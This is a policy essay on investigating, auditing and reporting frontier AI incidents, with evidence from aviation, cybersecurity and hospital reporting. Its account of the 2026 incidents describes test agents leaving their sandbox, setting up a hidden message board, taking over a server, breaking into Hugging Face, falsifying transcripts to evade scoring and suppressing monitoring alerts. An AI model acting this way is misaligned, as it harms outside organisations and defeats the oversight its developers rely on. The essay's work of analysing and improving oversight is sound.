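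In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the kind of material removed and state publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are considerably better than those METR and Redwood had at OpenAI in August. So far only METR has them, and assessors in Anthropic's lowest tier still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

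Redactions can still limit what the public learns. In November, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, although METR could publish its main finding that the pace had roughly doubled.

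A regulator can require cooperation that a contractor can only request. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Act also lets it evaluate the models. But a company that expects a fine will answer through its lawyers. A regulator may also be slow to conclude that its own rules contributed to the failure.

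The US National Transportation Safety Board avoids that conflict because it cannot fine anyone or write regulations. It investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed an independent agency of this kind for AI, which would look for the root causes of significant incidents and make recommendations.

An AI board would have to recruit from the small group of people who understand frontier training, many of whom work for the companies it would investigate. It would also need a secure place to run dangerous models, or the right to work inside a developer's own facilities. Developers could ignore its recommendations unless a regulator adopted them. These problems are good reasons to give the board subpoena powers and to place long restrictions on staff moving to and from the industry, but investigations should still not be left to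 developers.

Setting up such a board would take years. Until then, a state could put METR's list of access rights into law and choose the outside team itself. The developer would still preserve the evidence and explain its systems, but it could no longer decide when the investigation ended.

### Audits before anything fails

An audit can find an open internet connection or a missing log before an agent does. Illinois will require an audit every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call this a significant step beyond California and New York in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a broader move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

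Large frontier developers must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of qualifying as large. According to the National Law Review, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

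The auditor applies a weaker standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws. The auditor will therefore check the company against a framework the company wrote itself, which may barely mention how it isolates its tests.

California has started by regulating AI auditors, through two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, has the state's Government Operations Agency set rules for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted on McNerney's website. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency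 and integrity, CIO Dive reports. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, also describes rules for assessors but mentions no duty on developers to hire one.

Reuters (2026) reported in July that six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits by auditors whom the Commerce Department would accredit. For now, the closest thing to a national arrangement is the White House Accord of September 2026, under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to have an external auditor. The Accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

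An "audit" can mean a week reviewing a company's documents or a year working inside its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
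- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier.
- AAL-3 would have the auditor take still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It isn't yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

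Suppose a company claims that every test sandbox blocks the internet. An auditor who relies on the company's documents might check the configuration file. One with more access could pick a sandbox and try to reach the internet from it. To rule out deception, an auditor would also have to confirm that the company's list includes every sandbox, which is much harder.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They propose periodic reviews, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly. A yearly audit like Illinois' works better for things that change slowly, such as who may approve a test, than for the state of a particular sandbox.

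### Paid friends and tidy files

If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want researchers to explore other ways of paying for audits. They would have the auditors supervised by a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies and can bar those that do poor work. Some of the contributors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments and would gain from a larger market, but these proposals would restrict those organisations too.

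METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and taking no fees, though developers give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI provided $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face inquiry, which is small beside the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR said in August it had raised in six months. METR's dependence on developers for access is more serious. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation's need for good working relations with companies affected its judgement calls, including which redactions it contested. A legal right of access might solve this problem, though more donations won't.

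The small number of researchers is another difficulty. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners. His objection is fair, since the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's filter flagged would come to about 1.5 million for each of the six. They can work from samples and AI summaries, but should then publish how much they examined and how they chose it.

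Audits may also reward paperwork. Brundage and colleagues worry about a "checkbox exercise", so they would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected. An auditor who only read the procedure for OpenAI's automatic stop, which failed in September 2026, would have missed the fault, but one who asked staff to trigger the stop might have found it.

### What a violation costs

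California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Under the Illinois Act, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois can fine a developer for skipping the audit, failing to report an incident or departing from its own framework. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, so a victim cannot sue under it.

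The table compares the largest fines with two levels of yearly revenue. The lower is the state laws' threshold for a large developer. The higher is roughly the annualised revenue that OpenAI's chief financial officer gave for 2025, and the company has grown since.

| Law | Largest fine | At $500 million revenue | At $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
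| Illinois | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | At least 3% | 3%, or $600 million |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The staff time and computing for an Illinois audit as thorough as METR's Hugging Face inquiry could easily cost more than the fine for skipping it.

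Penalties for several violations can add up, and a court might treat each unreported incident as a separate violation. Publicity may matter more than the penalties. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November, has good reason to fear a published finding that it broke its own safety rules. But that pressure depends on somebody discovering the violation, and it is weakest for a company that doesn't need outside investors. A fine tied to turnover, like the EU's, remains a deterrent as a company grows.

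### Enforcement so far

The confirmed official responses to the 2026 incidents include requests for answers and at least one lawsuit. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorised activities. He also asked whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to information and, according to TechSpot, whether changes to OpenAI's Astra model make its behaviour harder to monitor.

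IAPP (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent a letter with 16 questions for a planned subcommittee investigation of the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by 1 October. Such letters can produce useful answers, but a company can decline to reply unless the committee issues a subpoena.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can demand documents and question employees under oath, so the state may obtain logs that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to hand over.

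## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about records and reports

There are three questions to ask of the evidence on these duties: whether good records help investigators find the cause of a failure, whether a legal duty makes records and reports more complete, and whether failures then recur less often. The answers can differ, because investigators may find a cause that the developer never repairs, and a company can file every report on time without learning anything from them.

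The AI incidents of 2026 are most useful for judging whether records help. Almost no legal duties applied to them, so they show little about what such duties achieve, and one year is too short to measure recurrence well. The Hugging Face intrusion left by far the most detailed records, and outsiders have examined some of them.

### Early signs and a late connection

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

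| Date | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents on a shared server that supplied software, and others began using it as a message board | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
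| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage of the server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and replaced it |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
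| 19 July | A third alert concerned OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated, and connected its agents with the attack on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | Outside scrutiny began |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published their reports | |

OpenAI's responders had some of the most important facts two weeks before the attack. On 27 June they worked out that agents were leaving one another messages. Yet OpenAI concedes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The security tool had worked, but the company lost track of the finding. More logging wouldn't have fixed that, but an incident register might have helped, because the observation in May and both later alerts concerned the same software service.

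The records were more useful for identifying the attacker. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. During its own investigation, it had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. Neither company could have identified the attacker as confidently from its own records alone.

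### What the outside investigators received

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files.

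METR tested whether this selection was complete by taking 15 messages about the attack and looking for the agents that had written them. It found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for runs that had used the main message board.

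METR then traced 100 random messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of another six. With one miss in 100, agents outside the set could still account for up to about 5% of the messages, but that is far better than 70%.

The fuller records changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that an entry showed a different command or result from the real one. It found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small experiments and easy to recognise once found, but METR's earlier scan for deception had missed them, and a more careful forgery would be harder to spot.

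METR lists other defects.

- The transcripts and messages together captured a bit over 90% of what agents did on the main message board. Some transcripts ended early.
- When a sandbox restarted, it lost the agent's recent activity. METR puts this loss at 3% to 4%.
- OpenAI retrieved exact times for only 20 actions. METR used them to check its own estimates of the rest.
- OpenAI had locked away the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR couldn't rerun it to see whether it would behave the same way again.
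- AI analysts did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages that the three researchers could only spot-check.

One example shows how much the last defect matters. An agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it routine diagnostics. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second AI analyst review it, which suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change.

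These defects cast little doubt on the main events, which left traces in many transcripts, on the message board and at Hugging Face. They matter more for claims that something didn't happen. For instance, METR found no agent that had rewritten its transcript, but it can't rule out that one did.

### The messages from before 6 July

The two reports appear to conflict on whether older evidence survived. According to METR, OpenAI attested that replacing the server on 6 July erased all the messages on it. OpenAI reports that on 5 July it took the old server offline and "preserved its storage".

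Both statements can be true, because the new server would have started empty even if OpenAI had kept a copy of the old one's disks. OpenAI's report also quotes the note that an agent left on 12 May, so some of the earlier record survives, though perhaps only in that agent's transcript. An outsider still can't tell how much of the old message board anyone could read afterwards.

METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement, dated 26 June. For the days between then and 6 July, which include the first alert and the decision to let the test continue, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR was missing no critical step. METR could request more data, but it had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence could have asked for the stored copy and checked that assurance against it.

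### What the records established

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they often knew the attack was outside their task. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of warning a person, but none of them did.

The transcripts also revealed a motive that a list of commands would not have shown. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which some tasks can't be solved in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scoring worked. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

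OpenAI instead describes the motive as finding or stealing the solutions. The difference affects the fix, because keeping solutions off the internet would stop agents from stealing them, but wouldn't stop agents that already have the answers from trying to hide how they got them. Addressing that would mean removing impossible tasks and training models not to deceive whoever scores them. METR's reading fits the agents' quoted reasoning better, though the AI analysts chose many of those quotations.

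Strong evidence links the impossible tasks to agents' use of the message board. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join it.

OpenAI then looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. It had trained the research model during the same weeks when agents were using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Its staff used AI to review the model's reasoning from past runs, and found that cheating and attempts to probe the systems around a task had both increased over training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

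In some cases, the scoring program had rewarded the misbehavior. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI also thinks that teaching models to work together through an approved tool led them to improvise their own communication channels.

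This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI could offer it only because it had kept the reasoning from old training runs. But repeating the training without the faulty tasks would isolate the cause better than a rising trend does. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products cut attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. So the bare test setup made the attack much more likely, whatever gave the model the tendency.

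### What OpenAI kept out of the inquiry

METR published its criteria for independent investigations on 28 July and reached a much narrower agreement with OpenAI the next day. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, including one it had added itself about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

METR didn't examine three of its own topics: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned repairs. The May message boards and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July fell outside the dates it covered.

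OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from the removals marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. He thinks it is still unclear what the company knew and when. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since alleged in court that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

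METR argues that a narrow inquiry was better than none. It didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after their own incidents, and it stands by its findings. It also credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data when METR showed that the first set was incomplete. OpenAI didn't have to arrange the third visit, and without it the falsified transcripts might have stayed unknown.

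Calvin's criticism still holds. METR's report covers the agents in detail but contains very little about the staff. It can explain why an agent joined the attack, but not why people let the test continue after 27 June or restarted testing on 7 July. The public has mostly OpenAI's own account of those decisions. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

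### Whether the law required a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, California officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. It involved no injury, stolen weights or catastrophe, so only the category for deceiving the developer could have applied.

METR learned of the falsified transcripts during its third visit, five or six days after the hearing, and published the finding on 26 August. The public evidence most relevant to the deception category therefore appeared after the state had announced its conclusion.

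It may not have changed the answer, because the agents' deception was mainly aimed at a test's scoring program, and OpenAI reports that none of the falsifications it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the sequence is a good reason to require follow-up reports, since an official can't classify an incident on facts that nobody has found yet.

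GovAI reported that OpenAI notified the European authorities. It is unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to do so, because the AI Act covers models placed on the market, and most of the agents ran on an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The notification is evidence that OpenAI took the EU's rules seriously, but it might have notified the authorities without them. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

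If the law had instead required a report whenever agents got past a barrier that the developer relied on, OpenAI would have had to report its discovery on 5 July that agents controlled its server. The value of that report would have depended on the deadline.

| Deadline after discovery | Report due | Compared with the attack on 11–13 July |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 7 July | Four days before |
| 72 hours | 8 July | Three days before |
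| 7 days | 12 July | During the attack |
| 15 days | 20 July | A week after it ended |

Even a report on 7 July would have helped only if the authority had read it at once and persuaded OpenAI to keep the tests paused. OpenAI's own responders knew at least as much as the report would have contained, and the tests restarted that day.

### What legal pressure brought out

Authorities began demanding information after the disclosure. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve all material relating to the intrusion. The letter became public on 4 August. By then OpenAI had wiped and reinstalled compromised machines while containing the attack, so any evidence stored only on those machines was probably gone.

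The coalition also had little information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, but that model was the internal prototype.

California's attorney general, Bonta, obtained more information after opening an investigation in September and serving a subpoena in October. He sued on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were reported by the company itself and may not all have been attacks on outsiders, but there were far more of them than had made the news.

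However, we can learn little about causes from a total. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI gave no detailed information on dozens of these incidents, and his argument that the full extent of the problem is unknown because the company has not been transparent. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

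*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet ruled on that claim. If the case goes ahead, the records from May to July will matter more than those METR saw, because a court would need to know what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen before the attack.

All of this is at best suggestive evidence about legal duties. OpenAI may have given the figure of 80 willingly, and it had started a broad review of its models' activity without being ordered to. The subpoena also followed a famous incident, whereas a routine reporting duty would have to work for incidents that nobody outside the developer has heard of.

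### How long other incidents took to come out

The other incidents of 2026 show how much the delay can vary. In one incident from the California complaint, mentioned by IBTimes UK, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, in a case involving a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The first three break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests dating back to April, according to "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

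| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer or tester | When outsiders learned of it | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in missed by the first search | January | August | September | 7 to 8 months |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April | By late July | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| OpenAI: takeover of a German website | May | Unclear | 4 September, from Reuters | Over 3 months |
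| OpenAI: internet access in training | 26 May | About the same day | August | Over 2 months |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September (the Australian government) | 84 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's part |
| UK AI Security Institute: test of Claude Mythos 5 | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August | Unclear |

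The Hugging Face attack became public fastest because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and could describe the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

Anthropic could find the January break-in only because it had kept its old transcripts. But keeping them wasn't enough, because a warning in January could have helped the affected organisation.

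The missing discovery dates are a problem because most reporting deadlines run from discovery. If OpenAI found the Australian access on 9 September, during its review of past activity, it told the government promptly. If it knew in June, it waited nearly 12 weeks. The 84 days could therefore reflect slow detection or slow disclosure, which need different remedies.

An average of these delays would mean very little, because the table contains only incidents that became public. OpenAI alone has counted more than 80 losses of control, and the incidents still hidden have, by definition, taken longer.

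### Whether failures became rarer

OpenAI's repairs in early July are the clearest evidence that fixing a known fault does not always prevent the next failure. After diagnosing how agents had taken over the server, responders removed a shared password, blocked the vulnerable functions and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents had found another way to the internet. The diagnosis was correct but incomplete, and the repair closed one route without changing the agents' tendency to look for others.

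Detection seems to have improved since then. OpenAI took more than a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack. In the training incident of 20 September, monitors raised the alarm within minutes, although the automatic stop failed. The events differed greatly in scale, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the new monitors.

Failures of oversight also continued. According to the Associated Press's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. This is worrying for anyone who relies on logs, but OpenAI did find and publish the problem, which a company with worse records might not have been able to do.

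A count of known incidents can't show whether the actual number is falling. If a company has 100 incidents in one year and detects 10% of them, then has 25 the next year and detects 80%, its known total doubles from 10 to 20 while its actual incidents fall by three-quarters. If a company stops looking for incidents, its known total could fall while the actual number rises. Developers also ran more capable models during 2026 and changed their safeguards several times, so even a perfect count would reflect several causes.

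There is no good comparison group, because no developer kept full records under a legal duty while a similar developer, running similar tests, had no such duty. The detailed cases also all come from organisations that chose to publish or were caught. OpenAI and Anthropic may look worse than their competitors partly because they searched harder for incidents.

A single case can refute a claim that something always works or never does. OpenAI's transcripts allowed outsiders to reconstruct an attack by hundreds of agents and to challenge the company's account of the motive, so detailed records can help investigators find causes. The failed repair of 6 July shows that finding one cause isn't always enough. We can't estimate from a handful of incidents in a single year how often records lead to a lasting repair, or whether a legal duty makes that more likely.

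## What evidence from other industries shows

Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have decades of incident records, so researchers in those fields can sometimes measure what nobody can yet measure in AI. Aviation and cybersecurity have detailed cases in which investigators found a cause or failed to find one. Medicine has the best figures on how many harmful events are reported. In all three fields, the evidence that reporting makes failures less common is weaker.

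### Two years without the flight recorders

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had two recorders. One stored at least 25 hours of flight data, covering about 1,300 kinds of measurement, and the other stored at least two hours of cockpit sound. Both lay on the ocean floor until May 2011. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, published its first two reports without them, so the case shows what the same investigators could establish with and without the records.

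BEA's *Interim report* (2009), published a month after the crash, contains no description of how it happened. By December the investigators had a catalogue of debris with about 1,000 entries. Marks on part of the wing showed that the flaps were retracted at impact. Three oxygen-mask containers were still shut when the impact bent them, which suggests that the cabin hadn't lost pressure. The investigators were also studying the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and earlier flights on which speed readings had failed. But they wrote in BEA's *Interim Report n°2* (2009) that the causes "have still not been determined".

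The recorders provided evidence that the debris couldn't, mainly about what the crew did. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes, the speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilots then made inappropriate control inputs. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the readings failed.

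This changed what the BEA could recommend. Its December 2009 recommendations concerned flight recorders and aircraft certification. The full list of 41 also covers pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit display design. If the investigation had ended in 2009, it might have led to better probes without better preparing pilots for the next loss of speed readings.

The recorders didn't settle everything. Nobody could recover the ice, so the BEA still calls the blockage only likely. To explain why the crew missed the stall, investigators had to reconstruct what the displays were showing and bring in specialists in human behaviour. Some of the new knowledge came from the main wreckage, which search teams also found. We can't infer from a single crash how often recorders change an investigation's findings.

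The recorders survived, but nobody could reach them for two years, and the BEA later made recommendations on transmitting flight data. A developer can get similar protection by copying its logs off the test machines during a run.

### A log that one customer had paid for

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read mailboxes at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's online email service. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations for its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

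The State Department was the first victim to notice the attack. It had bought a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, which customers without the premium service couldn't see, and its security team had written an alert for unusual entries. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but staff investigated and the next day contacted Microsoft, which had not detected the attack.

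Detection therefore depended on a log, a rule for reading it and a team that took the alert seriously. The case can't show how much each of these mattered, because another customer might have had the same log and never looked at it. The Board still recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of logging by default at no extra charge. That makes sense, because even a very good security team can't search a log that its supplier hasn't provided.

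The logs were much less help in explaining how the attack began. The hackers had forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft assigned a team to each of its 46 hypotheses about how they got the key, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer, but nine months later it still didn't know.

In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file saved when a computer fails. The Board found that Microsoft had "no evidence or logs" showing the key in such a file. Microsoft admitted to the Board in November that the announcement was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Without the relevant records, Microsoft had published a plausible explanation that it could not support.

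Short log retention may also have obscured when the attack began. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, 31 days before the State Department noticed anything, and it normally kept logs for 30 days. The Board heard that the attack may have begun earlier.

Microsoft could stop the attack without knowing how the theft happened. It invalidated the key in late June, and the hackers almost immediately went back to phishing, which suggests that their access had ended. The Board also identified several faults that had made the stolen key so useful:

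- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so.
- It stopped replacing such keys altogether in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage.
- No system warned staff that an old key was still active.
- A software flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open the mailboxes of businesses and governments.

The Board was confident enough in this evidence to call the intrusion preventable. An investigation with incomplete records can therefore still lead to useful repairs. But the Board couldn't establish whether the hackers had taken other keys too. Microsoft also never found the route they used, so it can't be sure that route is closed.

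### How much harm hospitals notice

To measure how many incidents go unreported, researchers need a second way of finding them. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used the medical records of a national random sample of 780 patients who were in hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers checked the records for harm caused by medical care, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on the same events.

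HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that reporting systems had captured only about 14% of harmful events, although all of the hospitals studied had such systems and their administrators relied heavily on them. Administrators said that staff hadn't seen 61% of the events as something to report. Staff usually reported events like the remaining 25% but hadn't reported these.

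Even the most serious patient harm often went unreported. HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported* mentions that staff reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

The sample is old and covers only Medicare patients. Reviewers also couldn't count harm that was missing from the medical record, so the true share of events that were reported would be even lower than 14%.

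HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that the share had risen to about half. The improvement is probably smaller than it seems, because the newer study also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of monitoring. The table estimates what happened to every 100 harmful events in each study. For the first study, the later steps use figures that Levy (2012), in *Tracking Adverse Events*, took from the original report. For the second, they use figures from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

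| Out of 100 harmful events | Patients in 2008 | Follow-up study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital captured the event | 14 | 51 |
| Hospital investigated it | 10 | 18 |
| Investigation led to a change | 2 | 12 |

These are rough numbers. The first study followed 40 reported events, of which hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after five. The second had enough information on 48 captured events, of which hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. The second study counted staff training as an improvement, which is a less demanding standard than a change of policy.

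Most events in the first study were never reported, while in the second the hospital knew about many events and didn't investigate them. Skipping an investigation is sometimes sensible, because another look at a familiar problem may teach nothing new. But an AI company could likewise record many failures in its incident register and leave most of them unexplained.

The newer study also supports automated monitoring. Hospitals most often caught events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). An AI developer can search its transcripts in much the same way, without depending on a busy engineer to recognise an incident and report it.

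Someone should also test the detection system. In 2012, the bodies that accredit hospitals told HHS OIG that they didn't examine how hospitals collected incidents unless evidence of a problem emerged. That is a poor rule, because a system that misses most incidents will also miss most of the evidence that it is failing.

### When the law requires a report

In 2008, about half of American states had systems for collecting reports of hospital harm. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* checked whether a sample of harmful events had reached them. An estimated 12% of all harmful events fell under a state's reporting rules, but hospitals reported only 1%, or about one in 12 of the reportable events.

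Most of the events that hospitals should have reported to the state had never entered their own incident systems, so the people responsible for reporting may not have known about them. Concealment was therefore probably not the main reason hospitals failed to report. A reporting duty achieves little if the organisation doesn't also have to look for incidents.

Hospitals often failed to report events they knew about, even when reporting was required. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* compares 15 captured events that federal or state rules required hospitals to report with 79 that no rule covered. (CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare.) Hospitals reported five of the 15. If they captured about half of all reportable events, as they did for harm in general, they would have reported roughly one in six to an authority.

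The table sets this result beside two comparisons from Dixon and Frase.

| What researchers counted | Under a reporting duty | Without the duty | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events that US hospitals had captured | 5 of 15 reported outside the hospital | 7 of 79 | Few events, and the required ones were probably graver |
| Events in New York hospitals, 1998–2003 or a similar period | 11,028 in a mandatory state system | 176 in a voluntary national one | The voluntary system covered only grave events |
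| US crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance | 522 recorded, July 2021 to May 2023 | 42 investigated, 2016 to 2021 | Investigating a crash takes far more work than recording one, and use of the technology was growing |

All three point in the same direction. In the hospital comparison, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time if the duty and the nature of the events made no difference. But a hospital may be more willing to report a death than a minor injury whether or not a law requires it, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the duty. The crash figures show that the federal order of 2021 gave regulators much more information, but the twelvefold difference does not measure the order's effect.

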